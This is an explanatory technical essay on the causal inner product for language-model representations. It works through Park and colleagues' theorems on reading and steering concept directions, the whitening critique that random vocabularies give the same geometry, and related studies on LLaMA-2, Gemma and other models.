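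Published plots of language models' principal components also show parallel differences in many cases, which the theorem doesn't require. Large distortions in the parts of the representations that don't affect the output would hide these parallels. Marconato and colleagues suggest that the number of coordinates, the architecture or the training algorithm may favour some of the equivalent models over others.

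## What is the causal inner product, and how does it pick a direction?

A causal inner product is an inner product under which concepts that can vary independently, such as the language of a word and whether it refers to a man or a woman, have orthogonal directions. Park and colleagues proposed it in 2023 for the final layer of a language model, where the output probabilities don't determine the angles between directions. It converts a direction that measures a concept into one that changes the concept without changing independent concepts. Park and colleagues estimate the inner product from the covariance of the unembedding vectors, which relies on an assumption about the model's vocabulary.

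### Word pairs and causal separability

Park and colleagues treat a concept W as a hidden variable that the text influences and that influences the next word. Each concept has two values in a fixed order, so male⇒female and female⇒male have opposite signs. They call the word pairs that specify W, such as "king" and "queen", counterfactual pairs. If the differences within these pairs all point the same way, the shared direction is the concept's unembedding representation, γ_W, which is unique up to positive scale.

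Two concepts W and Z are causally separable if every combination of their values is possible. The words "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover the four combinations of male⇒female and English⇒French, so these concepts are separable. English⇒French and English⇒Russian are not, because a word can't be switched to both French and Russian at once. Separability doesn't depend on how often each combination occurs, so language and gender would still be separable if nearly all French texts were about men.

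### One direction for reading and another for changing

The first theorem in the paper connects γ_W to measurement. For any counterfactual pair,

log [P(queen | x) / P(king | x)] = a λ(x)·γ_W,

where a is a positive number that depends on the pair. The proof is the calculation with "année" and "año", applied to a whole family of pairs that share a direction, so γ_W is a probe on the context embedding λ.

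Changing a concept requires adding a vector to the context embedding λ, so Park and colleagues also define a concept's embedding representation, λ_W. They start with pairs of texts such as "He is the monarch of England," and "She is the monarch of England,". The second text must make the female value more probable, and for every separable concept Z, the probability of Z given W must be the same after both texts. If the difference between the two context embeddings points the same way for all such pairs, that direction is λ_W.

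The measurement theorem turns these requirements on probabilities into requirements on vectors:

λ_W·γ_W > 0, and λ_W·γ_Z = 0 for every Z that is separable from W.

The second theorem, on intervention, then follows. Adding cλ_W to a context embedding changes the log-odds of "queen" against "king" by a·c·(λ_W·γ_W), which grows with c. It doesn't change the log-odds of "roi" against "king", because that change is a multiple of λ_W·γ_Z, which is zero.

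These conditions define a steering vector by its effect on other concepts. Their only constraint on the Euclidean angle between λ_W and γ_W is that it be less than 90 degrees.

### An example with four words

Suppose a model's embeddings have two coordinates and its vocabulary has four words. Let W be the concept male⇒female, with γ_W = (1, 0), and Z be English⇒French, with γ_Z = (1, 1). If "king" is at (0, 0), then "queen" is at (1, 0), "roi" at (1, 1) and "reine" at (2, 1). We want to make the next word feminine, starting from a text whose context embedding is (0, 0), so that all four words are equally likely.

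| Word | Before | After adding (2, 0) | After adding (2, −2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| king | 25% | 1.4% | 6.0% |
| queen | 25% | 10.5% | 44.0% |
| roi | 25% | 10.5% | 6.0% |
| reine | 25% | 77.6% | 44.0% |

Both vectors raise the probability of a feminine word from 50% to 88%. The probe γ_W reads gender well, but adding (2, 0), which points along γ_W, also raises the probability of a French word from 50% to 88%, because γ_W·γ_Z = 1. Adding (2, −2) leaves that probability at 50%, because (1, −1)·(1, 1) = 0.

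An inner product can supply the better vector. Take the matrix M with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2), which appeared at the start as an example of how angles depend on M. Under this inner product γ_W and γ_Z are orthogonal, and

Mγ_W = (1, −1),

which is the steering direction that leaves language alone. In the same way, Mγ_Z = (0, 1) changes the language and leaves gender alone.

This works for any causal inner product, because γ_WᵀMγ_Z = 0 for every concept Z separable from W. The vector Mγ_W therefore has a dot product of zero with each γ_Z. Its dot product with γ_W is the squared length of γ_W under M, which is positive, so Mγ_W meets both conditions for λ_W. If γ_W and the vectors γ_Z span the whole space, Mγ_W is the only direction that meets them.

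### Why training doesn't fix the inner product

One might hope that training a model picks out the right M. Park and colleagues show that the training objective can't do this by itself. Take any invertible matrix A and any vector β, and replace every unembedding vector γ(y) with Aγ(y) + β and every context embedding λ(x) with A⁻ᵀλ(x). The new score for a token is

(A⁻ᵀλ(x))·(Aγ(y) + β) = λ(x)·γ(y) + λ(x)·(A⁻¹β).

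The last term is the same for every token, so it multiplies the top and bottom of the softmax by the same factor and cancels. Every next-token probability therefore stays the same, whatever the preceding text. The usual training loss depends only on these probabilities, so it is equal for both versions.

In the four-word example, let A have the rows (1, −1) and (0, 1). The words "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" move to (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The Euclidean angle between the gender and language directions increases from 45 to 90 degrees. The steering vector (1, −1) becomes (1, 0), which is also the new direction for reading gender. Both versions give identical probabilities, but only in the second can someone steer gender with the probe without also changing the language.

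Park and colleagues use the same idea to unify the two representations. If A is the square root of M, the transformed reading direction and the transformed steering direction of each concept are the same vector. The same A works for every concept. Ordinary cosines in the new coordinates equal the causal cosines in the old ones.

### Estimating the inner product from the vocabulary

Finding M directly would mean estimating thousands of concept directions and then searching for a matrix that makes the directions of all separable concepts orthogonal. Park and colleagues instead assume that for separable concepts W and Z, the scores λ_W·γ and λ_Z·γ are independent when γ is the unembedding vector of a token drawn uniformly from the vocabulary. For example, learning that a random token is French tells you little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. The derivation needs only that the scores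 are uncorrelated.

In the example, λ_W = (1, −1) gives "king" and "roi" a score of 0 and "queen" and "reine" a score of 1. The steering vector for context embeddings therefore also classifies the word vectors by gender without error.

Suppose d mutually separable concepts have directions γ₁, …, γ_d that span the space. Let G be the matrix whose columns are these directions, each scaled to length 1 under M.

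1. Orthogonality under M means GᵀMG = I, so M⁻¹ = GGᵀ.
2. The steering direction for concept i is Mγᵢ. The scores for concepts i and j are uncorrelated if γᵢᵀM Cov(γ) Mγⱼ = 0, where Cov(γ) is the covariance of the unembedding vectors over the vocabulary. The matrix GᵀM Cov(γ) MG is therefore diagonal. Call it D⁻¹.
3. Step 1 gives GᵀM = G⁻¹, so Cov(γ) = GD⁻¹Gᵀ.
4. If every diagonal entry of D is 1, this is GGᵀ, which equals M⁻¹. Hence M = Cov(γ)⁻¹.

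The steering direction is then

λ_W = Cov(γ)⁻¹γ_W.

For the four-word vocabulary, Cov(γ) has the rows (0.5, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.25), and its inverse is 4 times the matrix M that made gender and language orthogonal. The calculation uses only the word vectors, with no label for which word is French.

The formula succeeds here because each combination of gender and language occurs once. If half the vocabulary were French, with three masculine words for every feminine one, and the English half were evenly split between masculine and feminine, the formula would give a steering direction proportional to (1, −0.75). This direction raises the log-odds of French a quarter as much as the log-odds of feminine. The formula gives the right direction as long as the share of feminine words is the same in both languages, even if nine-tenths of the vocabulary is English.

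The formula looks like the linear discriminant, Σ⁻¹δ, but the discriminant turns a displacement between activations into a probe, while this formula turns γ_W, already a probe on the context embedding, into a displacement. Adding a vector v to the context embedding λ changes W's log-odds by v·γ_W and each token's score by v·γ(y). The variance of these score changes over the vocabulary is vᵀCov(γ)v. Among all vectors that change W's log-odds by a given amount, the one along Cov(γ)⁻¹γ_W makes this variance smallest. The variance counts every token equally, however unlikely the token is in context. In their later work on softmax, Park and colleagues instead weight tokens by the model's probabilities, so each steering step depends on the context.

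The estimate also makes the inner product independent of the choice of coordinates. When γ becomes Aγ + β, the covariance becomes A Cov(γ) Aᵀ, and the product u·Cov(γ)⁻¹v between two word differences stays the same. The steering direction becomes A⁻ᵀλ_W, which is how displacements of context embeddings transform. The result of Marconato and colleagues then implies that two models with identical probabilities have the same causal cosines, provided that both kinds of embedding span the space.

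However, Cov(γ)⁻¹ is one of several choices of M that are consistent under A. The covariance of the context embeddings over some set of texts is another, and it generally gives different angles. The case for Cov(γ)⁻¹ therefore depends on the assumption that separable concepts are uncorrelated across the vocabulary.

### What remains free

Even a perfect list of separable concepts wouldn't determine M completely. A symmetric d × d matrix has d(d + 1)/2 free entries, and making d directions mutually orthogonal imposes d(d − 1)/2 conditions. That leaves d free values, which are the diagonal entries of D. For LLaMA-2 7B, d is 4,096. Park and colleagues have no principle for choosing these values and set them all to 1.

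Every causal inner product gives the same steering direction for each concept in the basis. The vector Mγ₁ must be orthogonal to γ₂, …, γ_d. In d dimensions, only one line is orthogonal to d − 1 independent vectors, so Mγ₁ lies on that line for every causal inner product. Positive definiteness determines which way it points along the line. In the example, the causal inner products are the matrices with rows (s, −s) and (−s, s + t), for any positive s and t. The steering direction for gender is s(1, −1) and the one for language is t(0, 1), so s and t change only their lengths.

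The free numbers s and t matter more for directions outside the basis. For example, the combined change from "king" to "reine" is γ_W + γ_Z = (2, 1). Multiplying it by M gives (s, t − s), whose direction depends on the ratio of s to t. With the evenly split vocabulary, Cov(γ)⁻¹ has s = t, so the combined steering vector points along (1, 0). If nine-tenths of the vocabulary is English, t is about 2.8 times s and the vector rotates by 61 degrees. The causal cosine between γ_W and the combined change also falls from 0.71 to 0.51.

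This affects languages in particular. English⇒French and English⇒German aren't separable, so they can't both belong to the same set of mutually separable concepts. The steering direction of the one left out can rotate with D unless it has a full set of separable concepts of its own. The cosine between the two also depends on D. If we set D to 1, that cosine depends on how many tokens of each language the vocabulary contains. The cosines between basis concepts are exactly zero for any D, but the sizes of the other cosines can depend on D.

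The uniqueness argument also needs a full basis. With 27 concepts, even if the other 26 were all separable from W, the vectors that leave those 26 unchanged would still fill 4,070 of the 4,096 dimensions, and half of these vectors would raise W. In practice, the covariance formula picks one direction, using thousands of dimensions for which nobody has named a concept.

### The 27 concepts in LLaMA-2

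Park and colleagues tested the construction on LLaMA-2 7B, with between 4 and 63 word pairs per concept. Most of the pairs come from the Bigger Analogy Test Set, a standard collection of word analogies, and ChatGPT-4 supplied those for eight concepts, including all four language pairs. Some examples:

| Concept | Example | Word pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Noun ⇒ plural | album, albums | 63 |
| French ⇒ Spanish | année, año | 35 |
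| Lower case ⇒ upper case | always, Always | 34 |
| Frequent ⇒ infrequent | bad, terrible | 32 |
| Thing ⇒ part | bus, seats | 13 |
| Male ⇒ female | actor, actress | 11 |
| Pronoun ⇒ possessive | he, his | 4 |

The relation of a thing to its part was the only concept that failed the alignment test against a baseline of 100,000 random word pairs. "Thing ⇒ part" may not be a single concept, because the relation between a bus and its seats has little in common with the relation between other things and their parts. A shortage of pairs doesn't explain the failure, since adding "un-" to an adjective passed with only 5 pairs.

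A heatmap shows the absolute causal cosine for each of the 351 pairs of concepts. Most are close to zero. The larger values form blocks, mainly among the ten verb-form concepts and among the four language pairs, where one would expect concepts not to be separable. Lee and colleagues caution that near-orthogonality is weak evidence, because even random concepts are nearly orthogonal in so many dimensions.

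Some of the larger values are harder to reconcile with the definition. Capitalisation has a noticeable cosine with every language pair except French⇒Spanish. Park and colleagues suggest that this reflects spelling rules, since German capitalises all nouns and English capitalises more words than French or Spanish. That plausibly explains why the model associates capitalisation with language, but the two concepts are separable, as "always", "Always", "toujours" and "Toujours" show, so an exact causal inner product would make them orthogonal. Either the estimated M is slightly wrong for these concepts or the word pairs give slightly wrong directions.

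Park and colleagues also checked the assumption behind the formula. Over the 32,000 tokens, the scores for male⇒female and English⇒French were uncorrelated, while those for two verb endings were correlated. This isn't independent evidence. With M = Cov(γ)⁻¹, the covariance of the two scores is

λ_WᵀCov(γ)λ_Z = γ_WᵀCov(γ)⁻¹γ_Z,

which is the same number as the entry in the heatmap.

### Reading Wikipedia and replacing the king

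The tests on running text use context embeddings, which were not used to estimate γ_W or M. For the French–Spanish test, Park and colleagues took word pairs such as "musique" and "música" from a bilingual dictionary and collected Wikipedia passages that stop just before one of these words. The direction distinguished the two languages, which supports the measurement theorem but doesn't test the causal inner product, because the score γ_W·λ doesn't include M.

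Even when two concepts are separable, the direction for one can also distinguish texts that differ in the other. *When Language Representations Interact* (Marinov, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) repeated the analysis with eight languages in Qwen3-4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. In Qwen3-4B, the Italian⇒Portuguese direction partly separated French passages from Spanish ones, even though the two pairs have no language in common. The direction measures whether the model would give a Portuguese word a higher probability than an Italian one, and a Spanish passage may well raise the Portuguese word's relative probability more than a French passage does. The theory allows this because separability concerns which combinations of concepts are possible and doesn't rule out correlations between texts.

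The intervention test does depend on M. Park and colleagues constructed λ_W from word pairs, as Cov(γ)⁻¹γ_W, because it is hard to find texts that differ in only one concept. They took 15 texts after which LLaMA-2's most likely next word is "king", such as "Arthur was a legendary", and added αλ_W, raising α from 0 to 0.4. The male–female vector changed gender but not capitalisation, the capitalisation vector did the reverse, and the French–Spanish vector had little effect on either.

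The 15 texts don't amount to 15 independent tests of this, though. Adding a vector v to λ changes the log-odds of "queen" against "king" by

v·(γ(queen) − γ(king)),

which doesn't involve the text at all. The log-odds shift by the same amount after "Long live the" as after "Arthur was a legendary". The experiment therefore confirms a fact about the unembedding matrix, namely that Cov(γ)⁻¹γ_W has a large product with one word difference and a small product with another.

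The text affects which word is most likely, because the starting probabilities differ. After "The prince matured and eventually became the", "queen" became the most likely word at a vector strength of 0.3. "Queen" never ranked first after "In a monarchy, the ruler is usually a". At 0.4, the most likely words after that text were "woman", "queen", "female" and "her", in that order, so the vector had changed the gender but the top word no longer named a monarch.

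Effects on longer output seem weaker. Marinov and colleagues found that their vectors shifted the log-odds between languages in the expected direction in all three models, but gave only limited control over the text the models then wrote. They attribute this partly to words made of several tokens and to the way each generated token affects the next.

### How much better than the Euclidean inner product?

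For LLaMA-2, the Euclidean inner product already works fairly well. Park and colleagues report in an appendix that, to their surprise, most separable concepts are nearly orthogonal under it too. The causal inner product improves on it in two places. It greatly reduces the large Euclidean cosines between frequent⇒infrequent and many concepts that are separable from it. It also changes the results for English⇒French, which has small Euclidean cosines with the other three language pairs. Under the causal inner product, its cosines with French⇒German and French⇒Spanish are large, and it stays nearly orthogonal to German⇒Spanish.

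We would expect that second pattern if each language has its own vector. Suppose the vectors for English, French, German and Spanish are orthogonal and equally long. The differences French minus English and German minus French then have a cosine of −0.5, because the French vector is added in one and subtracted in the other. French minus English and Spanish minus German, which share no language, have a cosine of 0. Marinov and colleagues found a similar pattern among 28 language pairs, most of which were nearly orthogonal unless they shared a language.

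In Gemma-2B the difference is much clearer. The Euclidean cosines between concepts show no sensible pattern, while the causal ones look much as they do in LLaMA-2. Park and colleagues suggest that this may be because Gemma uses the same matrix for its input embeddings and its unembedding vectors, which makes the origin of the space meaningful. The origin can't be the whole reason, since γ_W is built from differences between word vectors, which don't change when the origin moves. Sharing the matrix could still affect the angles in other ways.

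All of these comparisons are between heatmaps, with no single number for how much closer to orthogonal the separable concepts become. Park and colleagues also did not repeat the king and queen test with the word-pair direction γ_W in place of Cov(γ)⁻¹γ_W. Steering with γ_W might have worked almost as well in LLaMA-2, where the Euclidean angles are already close to 90 degrees for most pairs of concepts.

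The training objective does not favour the Euclidean inner product, so something else must explain why it works. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) proposes that the explanation is gradient descent. The paper studies a simplified model of language in which both texts and words express a list of yes-or-no concepts, and a text may leave some of them undecided. When a text rules out one value of a concept, training pushes the probability of the corresponding words towards zero, which requires very large dot products between context embeddings and differences of word embeddings. Jiang and colleagues prove that, on a simplified part of this problem and from suitable starting points, gradient descent makes the steering direction λ_W and the reading direction γ_W parallel. Since λ_W·γ_Z = 0 for separable concepts W and Z, γ_W·γ_Z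 is then zero as well, and the Euclidean inner product is causal.

This is consistent with the symmetry argument, because the loss is the same for every choice of A but the path of gradient descent depends on A. The direction of steepest descent generally changes with the coordinates, which is also why ordinary logistic regression has a Euclidean bias. In simulations with three to seven concepts, the average cosine between the two kinds of direction was between 0.97 and 0.99.

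Jiang and colleagues also looked for the effect in LLaMA-2 7B. They averaged the differences between context embeddings of 150 translated sentence pairs and compared the result with the word-pair directions for the 27 concepts. The French–Spanish difference aligned best with directions for related language concepts. But the cosines were well below those in the simulations, so the context and word-pair directions for a concept are at most partly aligned in the real model. The comparison used γ_W and not the causal version, Cov(γ)⁻¹γ_W, so it doesn't show whether the causal version would have matched the translated sentences better.

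### Limits of the construction

The argument depends on the product λ(x)·γ(y), which exists only at the final layer. Layer 20 has no unembedding vectors, so the formula can't turn a French–Spanish probe fitted there into a steering vector. Park and colleagues leave the middle layers to future work, and do so again in their work on softmax. Someone could invert the covariance of layer-20 activations instead, but the argument about randomly drawn words wouldn't apply to that matrix.

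Each word in a pair also has to be a single token. LLaMA-2 splits "princess" into "prin" and "cess", so γ(princess) doesn't exist and the pair with "prince" can't be used. Some words are also fragments of other words, like "est" in "estuary", and filtering can't remove the noise this causes. Marinov and colleagues report the same problem and conclude that separable concepts can be only approximately orthogonal under the estimated inner product.

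The theory requires concepts to be binary and the next word to reveal their value. This suits tense, number and grammatical gender much better than truth. The difference γ(true) − γ(false) measures whether the model is about to write "true" or "false", which depends on the question as well as the facts. After "Denver is in Vietnam. Is that false?", the probe could easily disagree with the truth of the statement. A concept like truth may have no list of word pairs from which to estimate γ_W, and the formula can't be applied without it.

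## Does the causal inner product reveal structure or create it?

The causal inner product partly reveals structure and partly creates it. Using Cov(γ)⁻¹ as the inner product makes word vectors nearly orthogonal on average in any model, even an untrained one, so small cosines between concepts are weak evidence about what a model has learned. But it can't make the words of a real category resemble one another, and that resemblance disappears when researchers assign the vectors to words at random. The dispute began when Park and colleagues extended their theory from word pairs to categories such as "animal" and "mammal".

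### From word pairs to categories

Some concepts have no natural opposite. No word stands to "dog" as "queen" stands to "king", so word pairs can't define the concept of being an animal. Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, work with whitened word vectors instead:

g(y) = Cov(γ)^(−1/2)(γ(y) − γ̄),

where γ̄ is the average unembedding vector over the vocabulary. In these coordinates, one vector both reads a concept and changes it.

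Adding a vector ℓ for "animal" should make animals more likely without changing which animal is likely. All animal words must therefore have the same product with ℓ, and all other words must share a lower one, which a suitable choice of origin sets to zero. Park and colleagues scale ℓ so that g(y)·ℓ/‖ℓ‖² is 1 for animal words and 0 for the rest. The vector then has a meaningful length, and they prove that

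ℓ_animal·(ℓ_mammal − ℓ_animal) = 0.

So the mammal vector is the animal vector plus a perpendicular part that separates mammals from other animals. The animal vector is also perpendicular to ℓ_bird − ℓ_mammal, because making a text more about animals shouldn't favour birds over mammals. A set of alternatives such as mammal, bird and fish forms a polytope, a shape with flat sides, with one corner for each alternative.

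They tested this on Gemma-2B, where d is 2,048, using 593 noun and 364 verb categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words from general to specific. They estimated each vector with a version of the linear discriminant, which in whitened coordinates is close to the average of the category's word vectors. The cosines that should be zero under the theorem were close to zero.

### The same geometry in nonsense

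In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues ran the published code on categories that shouldn't have this geometry. They tried emotion words grouped under headings such as joy and sadness, and five lists of about a hundred unrelated words, one of which began "toaster", "penguin", "jelly". They also replaced the trained unembedding matrix with a random one. The plots showed much the same right angles and polytopes each time. They concluded that whitening and high dimension, rather than training, produce this geometry.

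The argument is exact when a model has no more tokens than dimensions and its word vectors are linearly independent. Whitening then makes all the word vectors orthogonal and equally long, whatever they were before. (Subtracting the average changes this slightly, but not the result below.) Golechha and colleagues illustrate it with six tokens, "a" to "f". They declare the first three to be "bleggs" and, within the bleggs, "a" to be a "lant". If the whitened vectors are e_a, e_b and so on, each of length 1, then

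ℓ_blegg = (e_a + e_b + e_c)/3 and ℓ_lant = e_a.

Both ℓ_blegg·ℓ_lant and ‖ℓ_blegg‖² equal 1/3, so ℓ_blegg·(ℓ_lant − ℓ_blegg) = 0. The theorem holds for categories that someone has just made up.

Polytopes arise even more easily. Any four points that don't lie in one plane form a tetrahedron, and in 2,048 dimensions a random point practically never lies inside the shape formed by a few others.

### How small is a small cosine?

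Gemma-2B has about 256,000 tokens, far more than its 2,048 dimensions, so whitening can't make all the token vectors orthogonal. But even random directions in d dimensions have cosines that average zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√d. That is 0.022 for Gemma-2B and 0.016 for LLaMA-2 7B, where d is 4,096. Golechha and colleagues argue that cosines must be clearly smaller than this standard deviation for orthogonality to count as a finding.

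Whitening brings every vocabulary to this level. Because the covariance of the whitened vectors is the identity, the average of (g(y)·g(y′))² over all pairs of tokens is d, and so is the average squared length. A typical product is therefore √d, or 1/√d of a typical squared length. Before whitening, the corresponding ratio is

√(tr Σ²) / tr Σ,

where Σ is Cov(γ) and tr adds up a matrix's diagonal entries. This ratio is never below 1/√d, and it is much higher when a few directions hold most of the variance.

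The heatmap of 27 concepts in LLaMA-2 contains 351 pairs. If the directions were random, the average absolute cosine would be 0.012 and the largest about 0.05. A reader can't tell 0.01 from 0.04 on a colour scale that runs up to 1, so the pale cells are no evidence of anything beyond chance.

The dark blocks are far above chance, but some of them may also appear without training. The changes from "accept" to "accepts" and from "accept" to "accepting" both subtract the vector for "accept". If the three word vectors are orthogonal and equally long, the two differences have a cosine of 0.5. So concepts whose word pairs share words can form a block in an untrained model, which could affect both the verb forms and the languages. The link between capitalisation and language is better evidence of something learned, because those word pairs are unlikely to share words.

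### What the plots can show

The hierarchy study plots the whole vocabulary on planes defined by two category vectors, such as animal and mammal. The mammal words land in the upper right, high on both axes. A commenter on the critics' post objected that all the mammal words were also used to estimate the animal vector, so they would land there anyway, as would the words on a nonsense list. After reading the code, the commenter added that the vertical axis seemed to be the mammal vector minus its component along the animal vector. If so, the axes are perpendicular by construction.

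The emotion test has a different problem. Golechha and colleagues expected joy words to score negative on sadness because the two are opposites, but the scores were spread around zero. The theory predicts zero, because "bliss" is no more a sadness word than "table" is. The difference ℓ_joy − ℓ_sadness represents the opposition, and one can add it to steer toward joy or subtract it to steer toward sadness.

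Park replied that the emotion plot hadn't used an estimated joy vector. Using the critics' word lists, he found a cosine of 0.22 between joy and sadness, ten times the chance level. One would expect a positive cosine between two categories with a common parent.

Despite these replies, if nonsense lists and a random matrix give the same plots, the plots can't be used to tell a trained model from an untrained one. Park agreed that the original experiments didn't have enough baselines, and the later version, published at the ICLR conference in 2025, added several.

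### Shuffling the vocabulary

The most useful control assigns Gemma's word vectors to words at random. Each word under "mammal" then has an arbitrary vector but still belongs to "animal".

Park and colleagues estimated each category's vector from 70% of its words and scored the other 30%. In the real vocabulary, the held-out words scored close to 1 on average and random words close to 0. In the shuffled vocabulary, the held-out words also scored close to 0. So although one can always find a vector that fits a nonsense list, it doesn't carry over to new members. Shuffling also removed the similarity between sibling categories. The cosine between mammal and bird, for example, was substantial in the real vocabulary and close to 0 after shuffling.

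The evidence for orthogonality itself is weaker. In the shuffled vocabulary, the parent vector was still orthogonal to the difference between child and parent because, as with the bleggs, the child's words are all among the parent's. Park and colleagues derive this in an appendix. To remove the effect, they drew a separate 70% sample for each category, so that the parent's sample no longer contained all of the child's. The cosines stayed near zero in the real vocabulary but fell to around −0.2 in the shuffled one, which they took as evidence that the orthogonality reflects meaning.

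A short calculation gives another reading. For random word vectors and plain averages, only 70% of the child's sampled words also appear in the parent's sample, so

ℓ_parent·(ℓ_child − ℓ_parent) ≈ −0.3‖ℓ_parent‖².

The cosine is then about −0.24 if the parent has twice as many words as the child, and −0.16 if it has four times as many. The shuffled values come from sampling noise in the parent vector. This noise has little effect on real categories because their words share a component that doesn't depend on the sample, but the held-out test had already shown that.

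Some of the orthogonality in the real vocabulary also follows from arithmetic. If each of the parent's words belongs to exactly one child category, and each category's vector is the plain average of its word vectors, then the parent vector is an average of the child vectors weighted by category size. The products ℓ_parent·(ℓ_child − ℓ_parent) must then average to zero under the same weights, but they needn't all be small. With mammals at (3, 0), equally many birds at (1, 0), and animals therefore at (2, 0), the two products are 2 and −2. So the informative result is that the cosines were near zero for individual categories.

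Directions for unrelated concepts were not close to perpendicular when Park and colleagues skipped the whitening and used the Euclidean inner product. This is the study's most direct comparison of the two inner products, but it is consistent with both explanations. Whitening may have revealed right angles that were hidden in the Euclidean coordinates, or it may have created them, as it does with shuffled words.

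Another control replaced each parent with a randomly chosen category. The cosines were then far from zero, which Park and colleagues took to mean that high dimension alone doesn't explain the result. But vectors that are nearly orthogonal by chance would also give cosines far from zero here. If a child c and a random parent r are orthogonal and equally long, then (c − r)·r = −‖r‖², and the cosine between c − r and r is −0.71.

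The study's intervention test has a similar weakness. Park and colleagues added a vector of length 1 for plant⇒animal to the context embedding. The log-odds of animal words against plant words rose by 5.1 on average, while those of reptiles against mammals changed by −0.06. However, they had estimated the vector from the same words. Two random lists of 50 words would give an average rise of about 9, since

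√(2 × 2,048 / 50) ≈ 9.

The changes for mammals and reptiles also vary around their average by 1.2 in either direction, enough to multiply or divide a typical pair's odds by about three. Whitening fixes this spread at 1.4 along every direction for two tokens picked at random, so the reptile and mammal words moved nearly as much as arbitrary words would.

### Evidence that whitening can't produce

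Whitening makes one of the original paper's main findings about word pairs harder to obtain. When there are no more tokens than dimensions, it makes the change from "man" to "woman" orthogonal to the change from "king" to "queen", because the pairs share no words. In LLaMA-2, each pair's difference still aligned with those of the other pairs for 26 of the 27 concepts, which would not happen with an untrained matrix.

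Marinov and colleagues ran the same leave-one-out test on 28 language pairs in newer models. Most pairs passed clearly, and even similar languages such as Dutch and Swedish did better than chance. They accept that whitening can make most concept pairs nearly orthogonal, so they look at the exceptions, which follow linguistic similarity. They also report that the four Germanic languages in Qwen3-4B form a tetrahedron roughly perpendicular to a vector for the whole family. Four nonsense lists would also form a tetrahedron, but that would not explain why more closely related languages are nearer each other in the model.

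Training alone, without whitening, can explain why word differences line up. In the simplified model that Jiang and colleagues study, a text that determines the gender of the next word must make one member of every male–female pair very unlikely. Every pair therefore gives the same classification problem, with the same context embeddings as data. If those embeddings stay fixed, gradient descent turns every pair's difference towards the same maximum-margin direction, as it does for a logistic probe on separable data.

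Jiang and colleagues also use gradient descent to explain why Euclidean angles work fairly well in LLaMA-2. Chance could explain this instead, because unrelated directions are nearly orthogonal under the Euclidean inner product too, unless a few directions dominate the variance. Such dominant directions might distort the Euclidean cosines in Gemma, but we can expect whitening to help there without assuming anything about causation.

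Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, attribute the geometry of categories to how often words appear near each other in text. Words closer together in WordNet co-occur more often, and this effect fades roughly exponentially with distance. From this pattern, they derive the order of the principal components for a small, symmetric tree of words. The first component varies only with how general a word is, the second separates plants from animals, and later ones separate birds from fish and flowers from trees. They found this order in word2vec, a simple method that learns word vectors from co-occurrence, and in Gemma-2B's unembedding vectors.

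We would not expect random vectors to follow this order, so the hierarchy is real. But a model could acquire it from word statistics without having directions that change one concept without changing the others. Whitening could even hide part of the hierarchy, because the order depends on some directions having more variance than others, and whitening gives every direction the same variance across the whole vocabulary. Variance can still differ between directions within a small set of words, but a tree that covered the entire vocabulary would lose its order.

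### Finding features with and without whitening

Sparse autoencoders provide a different kind of evidence. In *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025) designed one in which general features each have more specific features beneath them, and trained it on 186,032 of Gemma 2-2B's unembedding vectors. When they whitened the vectors, the word "Queen" activated features for royalty, for women and for words beginning with "qu". Without whitening, they found no features with a coherent meaning.

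This suggests that whitening makes real structure easier to find, since a random matrix contains no royalty feature. But the comparison is informal. Muchane and colleagues judged the features by eye, from examples they had picked to show variety, and they didn't tune the training settings for each version. A penalty that suits whitened vectors may be much too strong or too weak for unwhitened ones, which have a different scale. Two of the paper's authors, Park and Veitch, also helped develop the causal inner product.

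Whitening isn't always necessary for learning coherent features either. In the paper's main experiments, the same kind of autoencoder learned them from layer-20 activations that Muchane and colleagues had scaled to length 1 but not whitened. The causal argument for Cov(γ)⁻¹ doesn't apply at that layer anyway.

### Estimating directions without word pairs

All of these tests use single tokens, which excludes many concepts and leaves others ambiguous. "King" and "queen" differ in gender, but also in first letter and in rank as playing cards. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) gives the example of names such as "Babe Ruth", which belongs under "baseball player" but takes several tokens, and studies such cases in the middle layers.

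Nguyen and Leng (2025), in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, replace word pairs with pairs of prompts, for example one truthful and one untruthful. Their method, SAND, has four steps:

1. Subtract the negative prompt's activation from the positive one's, which gives a difference vector vᵢ for each pair.
2. Multiply each vᵢ by a matrix Ψ, which maps it into a space where concepts are supposed to be vectors of length 1.
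3. Scale the results to length 1 and add them up. This is the maximum likelihood estimate if they scatter symmetrically around the concept's direction.
4. Map the sum back with Ψ⁻¹.

Because Ψ⁻¹ undoes Ψ, the result is proportional to

the sum of vᵢ/‖Ψvᵢ‖.

The inner product therefore only determines how much weight each prompt pair gets. Suppose two pairs give the differences (1, 0) and (0, 3). The difference in means, δ, points along (1, 3). With Ψ equal to the identity, SAND gives both pairs equal weight and returns (1, 1).

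Nguyen and Leng also try Ψ = Cov(γ)^(1/2), which corresponds to the causal inner product. If the two coordinates of the word vectors are uncorrelated, with variances 4 and 1, the two differences have lengths 2 and 3 under Ψ, and SAND returns the direction of (1, 2). If all the differences had the same length under Ψ, SAND would return the direction of δ.

SAND works for truthfulness and at any layer that supplies activations. But it drops the requirement that made the inner product causal, which was that a concept's vector leave separable concepts unchanged. Nguyen and Leng define a concept as any vector of length 1 in the mapped space, so if the truthful prompts are also more formal, SAND's direction will include formality, just as δ would. They report that SAND monitors and steers LLaMA models better than existing methods, but good results wouldn't necessarily support the causal inner product,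 because SAND also runs with Ψ equal to the identity.

### Which claims survive

Golechha and colleagues dispute the evidence but not the algebra, so the theorems about word pairs still hold. It is still uncertain whether Cov(γ)⁻¹ is a causal inner product. Near-zero cosines can't settle this, since Cov(γ)⁻¹ would also produce them in a model with no concepts.

The causal inner product still has a practical use, because steering with Cov(γ)⁻¹γ_W minimizes the variance in score changes. This is a good reason to choose that vector when nothing more is known about which side effects to avoid. But the same result holds for any unembedding matrix, trained or random, so it doesn't show that the model itself separates concepts this way.

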